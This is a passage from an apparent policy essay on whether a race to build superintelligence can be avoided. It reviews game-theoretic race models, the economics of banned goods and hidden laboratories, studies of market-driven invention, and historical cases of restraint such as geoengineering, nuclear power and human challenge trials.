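|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 1 |

Only the two best outcomes have swapped places. As in Grace's game with a 50% chance of destruction, your best choice is now to copy your rival, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable.

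The order of the payoffs determines whether racing is forced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn against putting much weight on the numbers in such tables, but the numbers do affect how much trust a stag hunt requires. In the table above, holding back is the better choice if you think your rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0, that threshold falls to just over 11%.

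Those last payoffs come from *The Manhattan Trap*, in which Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be a stag hunt, or in their words a "trust dilemma". They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. These beliefs make people want to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds them should not want a race.

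A decisive advantage would have to include the power to defeat a nuclear deterrent. China or Russia would then have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the United States gained that advantage, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war small. Secrecy would not solve this problem, because foreign spies who got into the project would eliminate the lead, while keeping them out would make an attack more tempting.

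A project that survived this would have to control a system able to overpower the world's strongest armies. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities jumped very suddenly, because otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. But a sudden jump leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Whoever controlled it would also have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so winning the race could end democracy in the United States.

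This is a good reply to people who want to race in self-defence, but it is less persuasive to those with other motives. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and say that any "non-negligible" chance of these disasters is enough to make both states prefer restraint. That follows because they assume states want only security, and so value winning no more than a world where nobody races. A government that wants to dominate its rivals, or is sure that its values should prevail, might prefer winning alone and accept a 10% risk of catastrophe to do it, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma for that government.

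Even a purely defensive state may race if it distrusts its rival. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would remove that reason to build. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could do this because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would stand out from civilian AI, though they concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail. But companies train their ordinary commercial models in the same kind of data centre, so inspectors could not tell from size alone what a data centre was being used for.

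### How dangerous a race must be before restraint pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a prisoner's dilemma between two states turns into a stag hunt. A state that wins safely gets 1, a state that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − W, and both get −C in a catastrophe. A racing state that wins causes a catastrophe with probability h, which Roussel and colleagues set at 15% on the basis of surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses causes none. If its rival is pausing, a state also does best to pause when

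C ≥ W(1 − exp(−h/σ))(1 − P)/h − 1

Here P is the state's chance of winning if both choose the same policy, and σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is low, a small lead or a little corner-cutting decides the race.

If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, both race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses even if the other races. Doubling σ lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that races is then less sure of winning. So on these assumptions, a state can prefer a mutual pause without thinking that extinction is infinitely bad or even very likely.

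Unequal states may behave differently. If C is 2 and one state has an 88% chance of winning when both choose the same policy, that state pauses whatever its rival does, but the weaker state still races. This supports the claim that a leader's restraint would be wasted, though the weaker state would also pause if C were above about 3.6 and it could trust the leader.

However, the "moratorium" in this model is a pause rather than a permanent ban. When both states pause, one of them still wins the race, but without any risk of catastrophe. The model therefore compares a slow, perfectly safe route to superintelligence with a fast, dangerous one. It counts against the strong inevitability claim, since states might choose the slow route, but not against the weak claim.

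Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the race unfold over time and replace states with two firms that care only about profit. At each moment a firm picks a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a steady speed g. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Let λ be the constant hazard of disaster that would make an endless race worth what it is actually worth to the firms. The result has two cut-offs:

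- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not;
- between that and (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or keep to the speed of safety research;
- above (1 − g)α, restraint is still an equilibrium and endless racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both. These firms weigh only their own lost profits, not anyone's death, so it is striking that they ever hold back without a government forcing them to.

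The predictions of race models depend heavily on how much the people who cause a disaster lose from it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which an unsafe player who causes a disaster loses only its winnings. If players must be either always safe or always unsafe, being unsafe is the only equilibrium until the chance of disaster reaches 51.5%, and it remains an equilibrium up to 92.1%.

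The two papers also disagree about whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hide progress until they release a product. A firm that races unseen for a period L builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and at moderate levels of risk, firms abandon restraint if that delay is long enough. Outside evaluators who reported on unreleased models would shorten the delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge increased the danger because their teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. When firms can watch each other and respond, the same knowledge deters cheating. AI companies release models every few months and constantly adjust to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh are probably the better guide on this point. But even the restrained firms in their model keep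 improving AI at speed g forever.

### Why firms adopt a risky technology too early

Most businesses that use AI aren't racing to build superintelligence, but they can still adopt AI faster than is good for everybody. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's main example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8%.

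It is therefore best to adopt the technology first in the least dangerous sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it improves 1.8 points faster. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because, in the model, its harms grow along with its abilities, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large eventual benefits. If the damage is small compared with output, faster improvement instead calls for faster adoption.

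Private firms do not wait this long, because they keep all of the output and bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, and so be among the first to adopt it.

A tax can correct this if it equals the harm that the firm expects to cause and would otherwise ignore. In the example with slower growth, the tax would start at about 71% of output for a sector whose damage is four times its output and whose firms bear half of that damage. A single tax rate for every sector can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest what they call a regulatory sandbox, which bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves the rest free to use it. They prove that some such rule always does better than no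 regulation if firms bear less than the full damage. Because most of the economy keeps legal access, the sandbox resembles Kurzweil's narrow bans more than Joy's relinquishment.

These results are about the use of a technology that already exists and keeps improving at the same rate whatever anyone does, so they can't show whether someone will invent it. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger just by waiting. If people can learn about it only by using the technology, they learn less during a long delay. The model also has no foreign rival that might adopt the technology first.

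### How illegal markets respond to enforcement

Becker, Murphy and Grossman took illegal drugs as their example when they modelled what happens after a government forbids a good that people want to buy. In *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), enforcement works by raising suppliers' costs. Let c be the cost of producing a unit legally, A the extra cost of hiding from the police, p the probability of getting caught and F the punishment, expressed in money. A supplier who gets caught also loses the goods. Competition then brings the price to

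(c + A + pF)/(1 − p)

If c is $100, A is $50, p is 20% and F is $100, the price rises from $100 to $212.50.

The effect depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by one percent. The central estimate for illegal drugs is about −0.5, although good data are scarce. If that elasticity holds at every price, purchases in the example fall by 31% but spending rises by 46%, so a stricter ban draws more resources into the illegal trade. With an elasticity of −2, purchases would fall by 78% and spending by 53%. If everything still on sale is underground, the displaced share is 0.69 in the first case and 0.22 in the second.

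A ban also changes who the sellers are. When the United States prohibited alcohol, most legal producers left the business, and companies better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. That fits Kurzweil's fear about who would carry on after a ban. Harsher punishment also raises the price, so suppliers who escape punishment earn more than before.

Becker and colleagues conclude that when demand is inelastic, meaning that purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises, a ban is worth enforcing only if the good does more harm than its buyers gain from it. Otherwise a tax on legal sales is better, and it can reduce consumption more than a ban would. People who fear extinction from superintelligence would say that its harm easily exceeds its buyers' gain. A tax would also be of little use to them, since anyone who paid it could go ahead.

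Nobody knows the elasticity of demand for forbidden AI. If weaker systems stayed legal and did most jobs well enough, few customers would pay a large premium for an illegal one, and demand would be elastic. If forbidden systems could do things nothing else could, demand would be much less elastic. Barnett and colleagues call transformative AI inevitable partly because it would be irreplaceable, but the harder it is to replace, the larger the illegal market a ban would leave.

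The drug model also assumes that each unit costs the same to supply, so a small dealer can compete with a large one. A frontier model costs a great deal to build before its developer can sell any answers from it. To recover this cost, the developer needs enormous revenue, which is hard to collect in secret.

### What a hidden laboratory would earn

Let R be a hidden laboratory's revenue if nobody detects it, C its costs, p the probability that the authorities detect it and F the penalty. If detection wipes out the revenue, then

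expected profit = (1 − p)R − C − pF

Suppose it costs $2 billion to train and run a model and another $1 billion to hide the work, for a total cost C of $3 billion. The probability of detection, p, is 20%, and the owners regard the penalty F, including prison, as equivalent to losing $5 billion. The laboratory breaks even if R, its return if it isn't detected, is (C + pF)/(1 − p), or $5 billion, compared with $2 billion if the work were legal. If the probability of detection is 50%, it needs $11 billion. This is the price formula from the illegal market, applied to a whole project.

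In practice p depends on R, because customers may tell others about the laboratory. If each customer has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure is 18% with 20 customers and 63% with 100. With the costs above, the laboratory would have to charge each customer at least about $160 million to break even, however many customers it had. All these figures are invented, but they show why a hidden laboratory could not fund itself with cheap subscriptions as legal companies can.

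A hidden project might do better by selling only what its AI produced. It could trade on financial markets, or sell software and pretend that people had written it, and its customers would have nothing to report. This is probably the best case for a profitable hidden project, though its investors and engineers would still know about the AI. A gang that stole a finished model would also avoid most of C.

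The calculation exposes a tension between the inevitability claim and the underground claim. If companies spend billions on AI because they can sell it openly to millions of people, a ban removes most of their reason to spend the money. The more profit drives today's race, the less of that race would continue underground. Companies might still move to a country without the ban, where they could profit from open sales, and a company that expected the government to repeal the ban might keep a small team working in secret. But a large hidden effort would need another motive, most plausibly state power.

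For a secret state programme, R is the technology's value to the government's security rather than revenue from customers, and F is the penalty other governments would impose if they found out rather than a domestic fine. In a stag hunt, a government confident that its rivals were holding back would have no reason to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would cheat whenever it thought the gain outweighed the risk of being caught and punished, so a treaty would need inspections that raise p, the chance of getting caught, and penalties that raise F.

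## What statistical studies show about markets and invention

Race models assume that developers work on whatever they expect to be most profitable. Economists call this directed innovation, meaning that inventors respond to prices, market size and rules when they choose what to invent. The idea goes back to the British economist John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when something producers need becomes more expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. In the 1960s the American economist Jacob Schmookler showed that inventions and sales tend to rise together, and he thought sales were mostly the cause.

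It is hard to prove that large markets encourage invention, because good products sell well. A type of drug with many recent inventions will have a large market even if the market did nothing to encourage them. A scientific breakthrough can also make inventions easier and sales larger at the same time. To separate cause from effect, researchers need demand to change for some reason outside the field, such as a war, an oil embargo or a baby boom.

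### Energy prices and patents

The oil crises of the 1970s raised energy prices suddenly. In *Lessons From Patents*, Popp (2003) reviews his earlier study of how American patenting in eleven energy technologies responded to energy prices. He measured each technology's share of all successful domestic patent applications, so that a general rise in patenting would not look like a response to energy prices. The long-run elasticity was 0.354, so a lasting 1% rise in energy prices eventually raised the share by about 0.35%. More than half of the effect came within five years.

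If energy prices double and stay there, the share is multiplied by 2^0.354, or 1.28, so a field with 100 patents a year ends up with about 128 if overall patenting doesn't change. Energy prices would have to rise about sevenfold to double the number of patents. Ley, Stucki and Woerter found a similar response in 18 OECD countries over 30 years, where a 10% rise in average energy prices over the previous five years brought 3.4% more green inventions.

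Changes in what people invent can be easier to see than changes in how much they invent. Between 1960 and 1980, air conditioners sold by the American retailer Sears became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy prices had risen, their efficiency improved greatly while their prices barely fell.

Some fields responded far more strongly than the average. Solar patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975, which an elasticity of 0.354 can't explain. Part of that jump may not have been new research. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 1999), an early draft of the study, suggests that some of the patents were for "off the shelf" designs that inventors already knew how to make but couldn't sell while energy was cheap.

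The boom was also short. Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, since inventors had already made the easier improvements. Inventors were less likely to cite newer energy patents than older ones, which suggests the newer ones gave them less to build on. When he replaced his measure of useful knowledge with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce invention. A study of demand that ignores the supply of ideas can therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

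### Ageing patients and new vaccines

In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn used a gradual change in demand that no drug company could have caused. As the American baby boomers aged, the market for drugs taken by young people shrank and the market for drugs taken by middle-aged people grew. They sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from the 1990s to estimate how much each age group spent on each. They then calculated how much each market would have grown from changes in population and income alone, and compared this with the drugs American regulators approved between 1970 and 2000.

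A 1% increase in a drug category's potential market led to about 4% more new drugs, not counting generic copies. The response was about as large for drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market. These figures are large because potential market size leaves out changes in how much people of a given age spend. Actual sales grew by about 4% for each 1% increase in potential market, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to sales, an elasticity of about 1.

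The estimate barely changed when Acemoglu and Linn allowed for federal research funding, or when they left out the categories where biotechnology firms had been most active. It was much less precise when they gave each broad class of drugs its own trend, because populations age so smoothly that the effect of aging is hard to tell apart from a trend. They also found no clear link between the size of the American market and drug patents, which they call a puzzle. A measure of market size covering other rich countries did predict patents, perhaps because foreign companies take out American patents too.

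*Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* later reported a much weaker response, with an elasticity well below one half. At the average market size, one more drug of a new chemical type would require another $1.8 billion of revenue over the life of a patent.

Vaccine policy provides a sharper test because it changed the market suddenly. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American decisions meant to increase vaccination. In 1986 the government set up a compensation fund that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay for flu vaccines. These decisions affected vaccines against six diseases or groups of diseases. Finkelstein compared them with unaffected vaccines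 and found that the decisions led to a 2.5-fold increase in new clinical trials for the affected vaccines. Each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led to about six cents of extra investment.

But she found no effect on animal trials or patents, which come earlier in development. The data on these stages are poor, so she may have missed an effect. All six diseases already had vaccines, so the companies were improving known products. For several diseases, she concluded that the extra research was socially wasteful, because companies were mainly trying to take sales from each other.

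### Cotton during the American Civil War

Shortages, like growing markets, can redirect invention. In 1860 Britain got 77% of its raw cotton from the American South and 17% from India. When the Civil War began the next year, the Union navy blockaded Southern ports, and British textile output fell by as much as half. The mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and harder to prepare for spinning.

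Hanlon's *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (2014) used patent records to follow what inventors did next. Patents for three types of machine that separated cotton from its seeds or cleaned it rose sharply compared with patents for other spinning technologies. Simple improvements came within the first year and more advanced machines followed, with a peak three years into the war. Dobson & Barlow, one of the largest textile machinery makers, went through four cotton gin designs in four years. Hanlon estimates that the waste from using Indian cotton fell by 19–30% between 1862 and 1868.

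The machines also seem to have made Indian cotton more valuable for years after the temporary shock. Its price relative to American cotton fell at first, because it had become relatively plentiful, but recovered from late 1862 and stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became plentiful relative to American cotton, but too little of either reached Britain to interest inventors, and both stayed relatively cheap.

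This is probably the cleanest of the natural experiments, since the British government hardly intervened and the mills had no control over the war. But the inventors had an easy task. British mills had spun Indian cotton for years, so they already knew it could be done.

### Demand and the supply of ideas

By the late 1970s, several studies of individual companies had concluded that market demand was the main influence on innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed them and rejected that conclusion. They objected that the studies often treated any human need as demand. People have wanted to cure cancer for as long as they have known about it, so the need alone can't explain why a treatment arrives in one decade and not another. Demand in the economist's sense means what people will buy at a given price, and inventors can meet it only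 if science gives them a way. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, still found the research as a whole inconclusive about whether markets or technology drive innovation.

The studies of energy, drugs and cotton answer part of this criticism, because they measure prices and spending instead of needs. They don't show that demand is enough. In Acemoglu and Linn's own theory, the number of new drugs a year in a category is

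n = δπ − r

or zero if that is negative. Here π is the yearly profit from owning the best drug, r is the interest rate and δ is the number of new drugs that each dollar of research produces on average.

Suppose the best drug earns $100 million a year, a successful new drug costs $500 million in research on average, and the interest rate is 5%. Then n is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 new drugs a year, or about one every seven years. If the science were five times harder, so that each success cost $2.5 billion, the formula would give 0.04 − 0.05, which is negative, and nobody would do research. Quadrupling the profit would restart research. But if no amount of research can succeed, δ is zero and the size of the market makes no difference.

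This matters for the inevitability claim because its defenders assume that transformative AI is feasible. A trillion-dollar market is a good reason to expect people to try to build it. The size of the market doesn't show how hard the problem is, though the rapid progress of AI systems is evidence that research spending still produces large improvements.

### Inventions that markets neglect

A feasible invention may attract little private research even if it would be worth a great deal to the public. Grace gives the single example of penicillin, which waited eleven years for a serious attempt at development. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) measured the problem across cancer research, using a registry of clinical trials from 1973 to 2011.

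About 10% of patients with metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body, survived five years after diagnosis. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled such patients. For localised cancer, which hasn't spread, the five-year survival rate was about 70%, but there were only about 6,000 trials. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had returned, and only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer in the first place.

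Budish and his coauthors suspected that the cause was the length of the trials. A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, which takes more time when those patients already live a long time. The researchers compared a prostate cancer trial in metastatic patients, which took 3 years, with one in patients with localised disease, which took 18 years. An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies typically file for one before trials begin. A company that filed just before an 18-year trial would have only about two years of protection left when the trial ended.

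Several findings suggest that long trials, and not just harder science, help explain why research on early cancers is scarce. For some cancers, regulators accept evidence other than survival, so trials can be short even if patients live for many years. Among these cancers, those with higher survival rates did not get less research. Long trials also discouraged private funders more than public ones. Regulators had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, all on the basis of either evidence other than survival or publicly funded trials. Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays.

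Companies also do less research than would be best for society when the benefits go mostly to other people. According to Popp, the median energy patent saved industry $14.5 million in the long run, compared with about $2.25 million of research spending per patent. The inventor receives only part of such savings.

These results contradict the idea that inventors promptly supply whatever is valuable and possible. They are weaker evidence that companies will neglect transformative AI, because an AI developer can sell each improved model within months and use the income to build the next. AI safety research looks more like research on cancer prevention, since much of its benefit goes to rivals and the public and may take years to appear.

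### How taxes, rules and subsidies steer invention

The three changes in the vaccine market that Finkelstein studied were all government decisions. If inventors respond to prices and markets, governments can influence what they invent by changing either one. The car industry provides an example. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) examined patents from car companies across 80 countries over several decades. It classed patents on internal combustion engines as "dirty" and those on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as "clean". Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, tended to produce more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones.

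Companies' research also depended on what they had invented before and what others around them were inventing. A company with a long record in petrol engines tended to keep working on them. An early tax can therefore have effects that last and build on themselves, while a government that waits may need a higher tax to achieve the same change. This fits poorly with the Mechanize founders' view that technologies take much the same form whatever anyone chooses, because fuel taxes affected which kind of car engineers worked on, even though people wanted cars in any case.

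The wording of a rule can affect which features of a technology inventors improve. Most new American coal plants once had to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, since nobody gained by exceeding 90%. The Clean Air Act of 1990 instead limited total emissions and let plants trade permits to pollute. Popp found fewer scrubber inventions after that, but the new ones removed more sulphur, and in 1995 plants installed 11 scrubbers that removed at least 95%. A compute threshold could similarly give AI developers a reason to make systems just below the limit as capable as possible.

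ITIF's *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019) cites a study in which market-based policies consistently led to more innovation and other policies did not, though the review also describes clear performance standards as important. It reports that strict regulation attracts research to a country, which counts against the assumption that inventors always move away from strict rules. This evidence is a poor match for a ban on superintelligence, however, because environmental rules create customers for cleaner equipment, while a ban would create few customers except for substitutes and for tools to detect violations.

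Solar power is the best-known case of a technology that governments helped to make competitive. The patents of the 1970s did not make it competitive, and commercial interest faded when oil became cheap again in the 1980s, but governments kept paying for research. Japan began to subsidise rooftop panels on a large scale in 1994, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new panels an above-market price for their electricity for twenty years. Manufacturers, many of them Chinese, built bigger factories to supply these buyers and learned to make panels more cheaply. Panel prices fell by about 90% during the 2010s, and solar power is now one of the cheapest sources of new electricity in much of the world.

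Subsidies were not the only cause, since panel makers also benefited from the chip industry's long experience with silicon. But without them, it is hard to see who would have bought enough panels at 1990s prices to pay for that learning. A large market did advance the technology, and governments had deliberately created much of that market.

Governments could try the same approach with AI by subsidising narrow systems, such as those for drug discovery or weather forecasting, until these did much of what customers want from general ones. This would make general systems less profitable without banning them, but it would not eliminate them, just as cheap solar power has not eliminated coal. The approach also depends on research into narrow systems not advancing general ones. Better batteries do not improve petrol engines, but a better training method or a faster chip for narrow AI may help general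 AI just as much.

### How much research would follow the money

None of these studies measured AI research, so their elasticities can only illustrate what might happen if a rule reduced developers' expected revenue. The table shows how much research would remain if the elasticity were the same at every level of revenue. An elasticity of 1 is close to Acemoglu and Linn's estimate, and the lower values are closer to the later drug study.

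| Fall in expected revenue | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 84% |
| 90% | 10% | 32% | 56% |

The top row is the most reliable, because researchers mostly observed modest changes in demand. The bottom row is closer to what a ban would do, but the assumption of a constant elasticity is doubtful there, because a project with large fixed costs may stop once revenue falls below some level. In the example from Acemoglu and Linn's theory, halving the profit cuts the rate of new drugs by two thirds, and cutting the profit by three quarters ends the research.

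A high elasticity would make a ban more effective, while a low one would mean that scientific curiosity, public funding or the wish for military power does more than profit to keep the research going. Drug and energy patents are weak evidence of how governments respond when they think their security is at stake, so these studies are least useful for predicting a race between states.

Past research also remains available after the incentive for it disappears. If a ban removed the market for advanced AI but allowed research on related methods to continue, usable ideas would accumulate, as designs for solar equipment apparently had before 1973. If the ban were then lifted, development might proceed much faster than research ordinarily does. A government that expected this would have a reason to restrict some research as well as sales.

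The studies give little support to the strong inevitability claim, because they show that people can change which inventions appear, and in what form, through taxes, insurance rules and subsidies. They don't refute the weak claim, because each compares more of an invention with less of it, or one feasible design with another, over a few decades at most. Even if a 10% larger market brings up to 10% more new drugs, every possible drug might eventually arrive, or many might never arrive.

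## Profitable technologies that were delayed or given up

Through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, has collected historical cases that bear on whether people can pass up a lucrative technology altogether. A case qualifies if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of ethical objections or harms that would not fall directly on them, such as risks to other people. That excludes a company that drops a product because it doesn't work. It also excludes fear for one's own life, which Grace thinks could stop a race to superintelligence, so in that respect restraint may be harder in the project's cases than with AI.

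Researchers at AI Impacts find candidates by brainstorming, asking colleagues and reading, then choose the promising ones. They estimate what each technology would have been worth compared with what people did instead, and who could have collected the difference. By 2023 Jeffrey Heninger had finished three case studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven other plausible cases that the group has not investigated, including airships, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

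### Geoengineering

One kind of geoengineering would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (Heninger, 2023) estimates its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year. By mid-century, it could prevent $1–10 trillion a year in climate damage worldwide, while side effects such as reduced solar power would probably cost $100 billion a year or less. But no single country would receive the whole benefit, and a large country's net gain would be about $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself at least as cheaply with levees, and an oil company's gain looks marginal.

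Scientists themselves did much to hold back geoengineering. Before 2006 they treated it as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. That year Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo with an essay, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. But Heninger counts two attempts at outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against each experiment. Governments would not deploy the technology without evidence that it was safe, and opponents could cite the lack of evidence to argue against the experiments that might have provided it.

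The restraint has weakened since then. In April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. Mexico banned the company, but it carried on elsewhere. By spring 2025 it had launched 147 balloons and sold 128,000 "cooling credits", as Inside Climate News reported in *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*. A critic of the government's response said that a century of such launches would release less sulphur dioxide than an industrial plant does in two days. American regulators demanded information from the company under the Clean Air Act, although a law professor told SRM360, a website about sunlight reflection, that the act "doesn't squarely apply". Money may stop the launches before the law does. In December 2026 the company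 had 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, has far more money, having raised $75 million. It hopes that governments will pay it to spray reflective silica particles. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Stardust envisaged full deployment as soon as 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year, in a 2023 pitch to investors that it now calls out of date. According to Meyer (2025), its chief executive says the company will not deploy anything until governments authorise it. Stardust had considered an outdoor experiment for April 2026 but, according to SRM360's *Stardust*, has no current plans for one.

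Public funding has also grown. The British research agency ARIA is spending £57 million on the field between 2026 and 2029, including on a few small outdoor experiments, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a summit on deliberate climate intervention. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the field as coming into public view. Still, nobody has tried to cool the planet, though scientists first proposed it more than fifty years ago.

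### Nuclear power

Countries made opposite choices about nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, 94% of Italian voters rejected a plan to return to it. After the Fukushima accident that year, Germany decided to close its reactors, and it shut down the last in April 2023.

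The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Of the reactors begun in the United States after 1978, only Vogtle 3 and 4, in Georgia, were finished or nearly finished by 2023. Heninger was unsure whether activists had planned this outcome or regulators had no reason to care whether plants got built.

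His estimate for the United States in the AI Impacts case study shows how the method works. Electricity from a new American reactor costs about $150 per megawatt-hour, of which construction accounts for about 80%, or $120. South Korea builds reactors for a quarter of the American price. At South Korean construction costs, the total would be

$30 + $120/4 = $60

Heninger compared this with the cost of other fuels and assumed that nuclear electricity could be $20 cheaper than coal and about as cheap as natural gas. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. If a fifth of that switched from coal to nuclear, they would save

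0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year

Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year, and climate damage would fall by about $30 billion.

These figures depend on comparing nuclear power with coal. Between 2010 and 2022, coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% to 20%, while gas rose from 24% to 40%. Compared with gas, nuclear power would save almost nothing in direct costs. It would still prevent about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion of climate damage a year, but those benefits would go to the public, so they give power companies little reason to build reactors. Germany's sacrifice is clearer. Closing half of its reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and led to about 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. In return, Germans avoided about $0.2 billion a year in nuclear waste and accident risks.

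Restraint can also make a technology less attractive over time. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that companies built too few reactors to learn how to build them cheaply, so nuclear power stayed uncompetitive. The Kleinman Center's *An Atomic Solution to AI’s Energy Needs* describes how technology companies now want nuclear electricity for their AI data centres. This demand may make nuclear power more attractive even though its costs did not fall.

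### Human challenge trials

To test a vaccine, researchers usually vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who falls ill. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately expose volunteers to the disease, which takes fewer people and less time. More than 38,000 people offered to take part in such trials for Covid-19, but researchers ran one only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

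The final trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines took about four months, and AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have taken two. The pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion over 25 months. If challenge trials had shortened it by two months, Americans would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives, based on average monthly losses. Heninger's comparison of deaths in the years before and after vaccines became widely available gives only about 20,000 lives. Both estimates assume that factories could have supplied the doses two months earlier. A separate study, discussed in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, put the time saved at one to eight months.

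In the United States, ethics committees called institutional review boards can block research on human subjects. Congress created the system in 1974 after several scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board can expect public disgrace if it approves a harmful trial, but it gets little credit for approving one that saves lives. Researchers can't appeal its decisions. Boards have still approved dozens of challenge trials for other diseases. According to PharmaVoice, about 30 begin each year, or 2% of infectious-disease trials. This is therefore a case of slowing a technology down, and a vaccine still arrived.

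It is also unclear how strongly anyone was tempted. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars more in profit by launching two months sooner. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* treats this as less certain, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. AI Impacts calls uncertainty about who could have captured the value the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. The temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

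### Cloning, supersonic flight and mirror life

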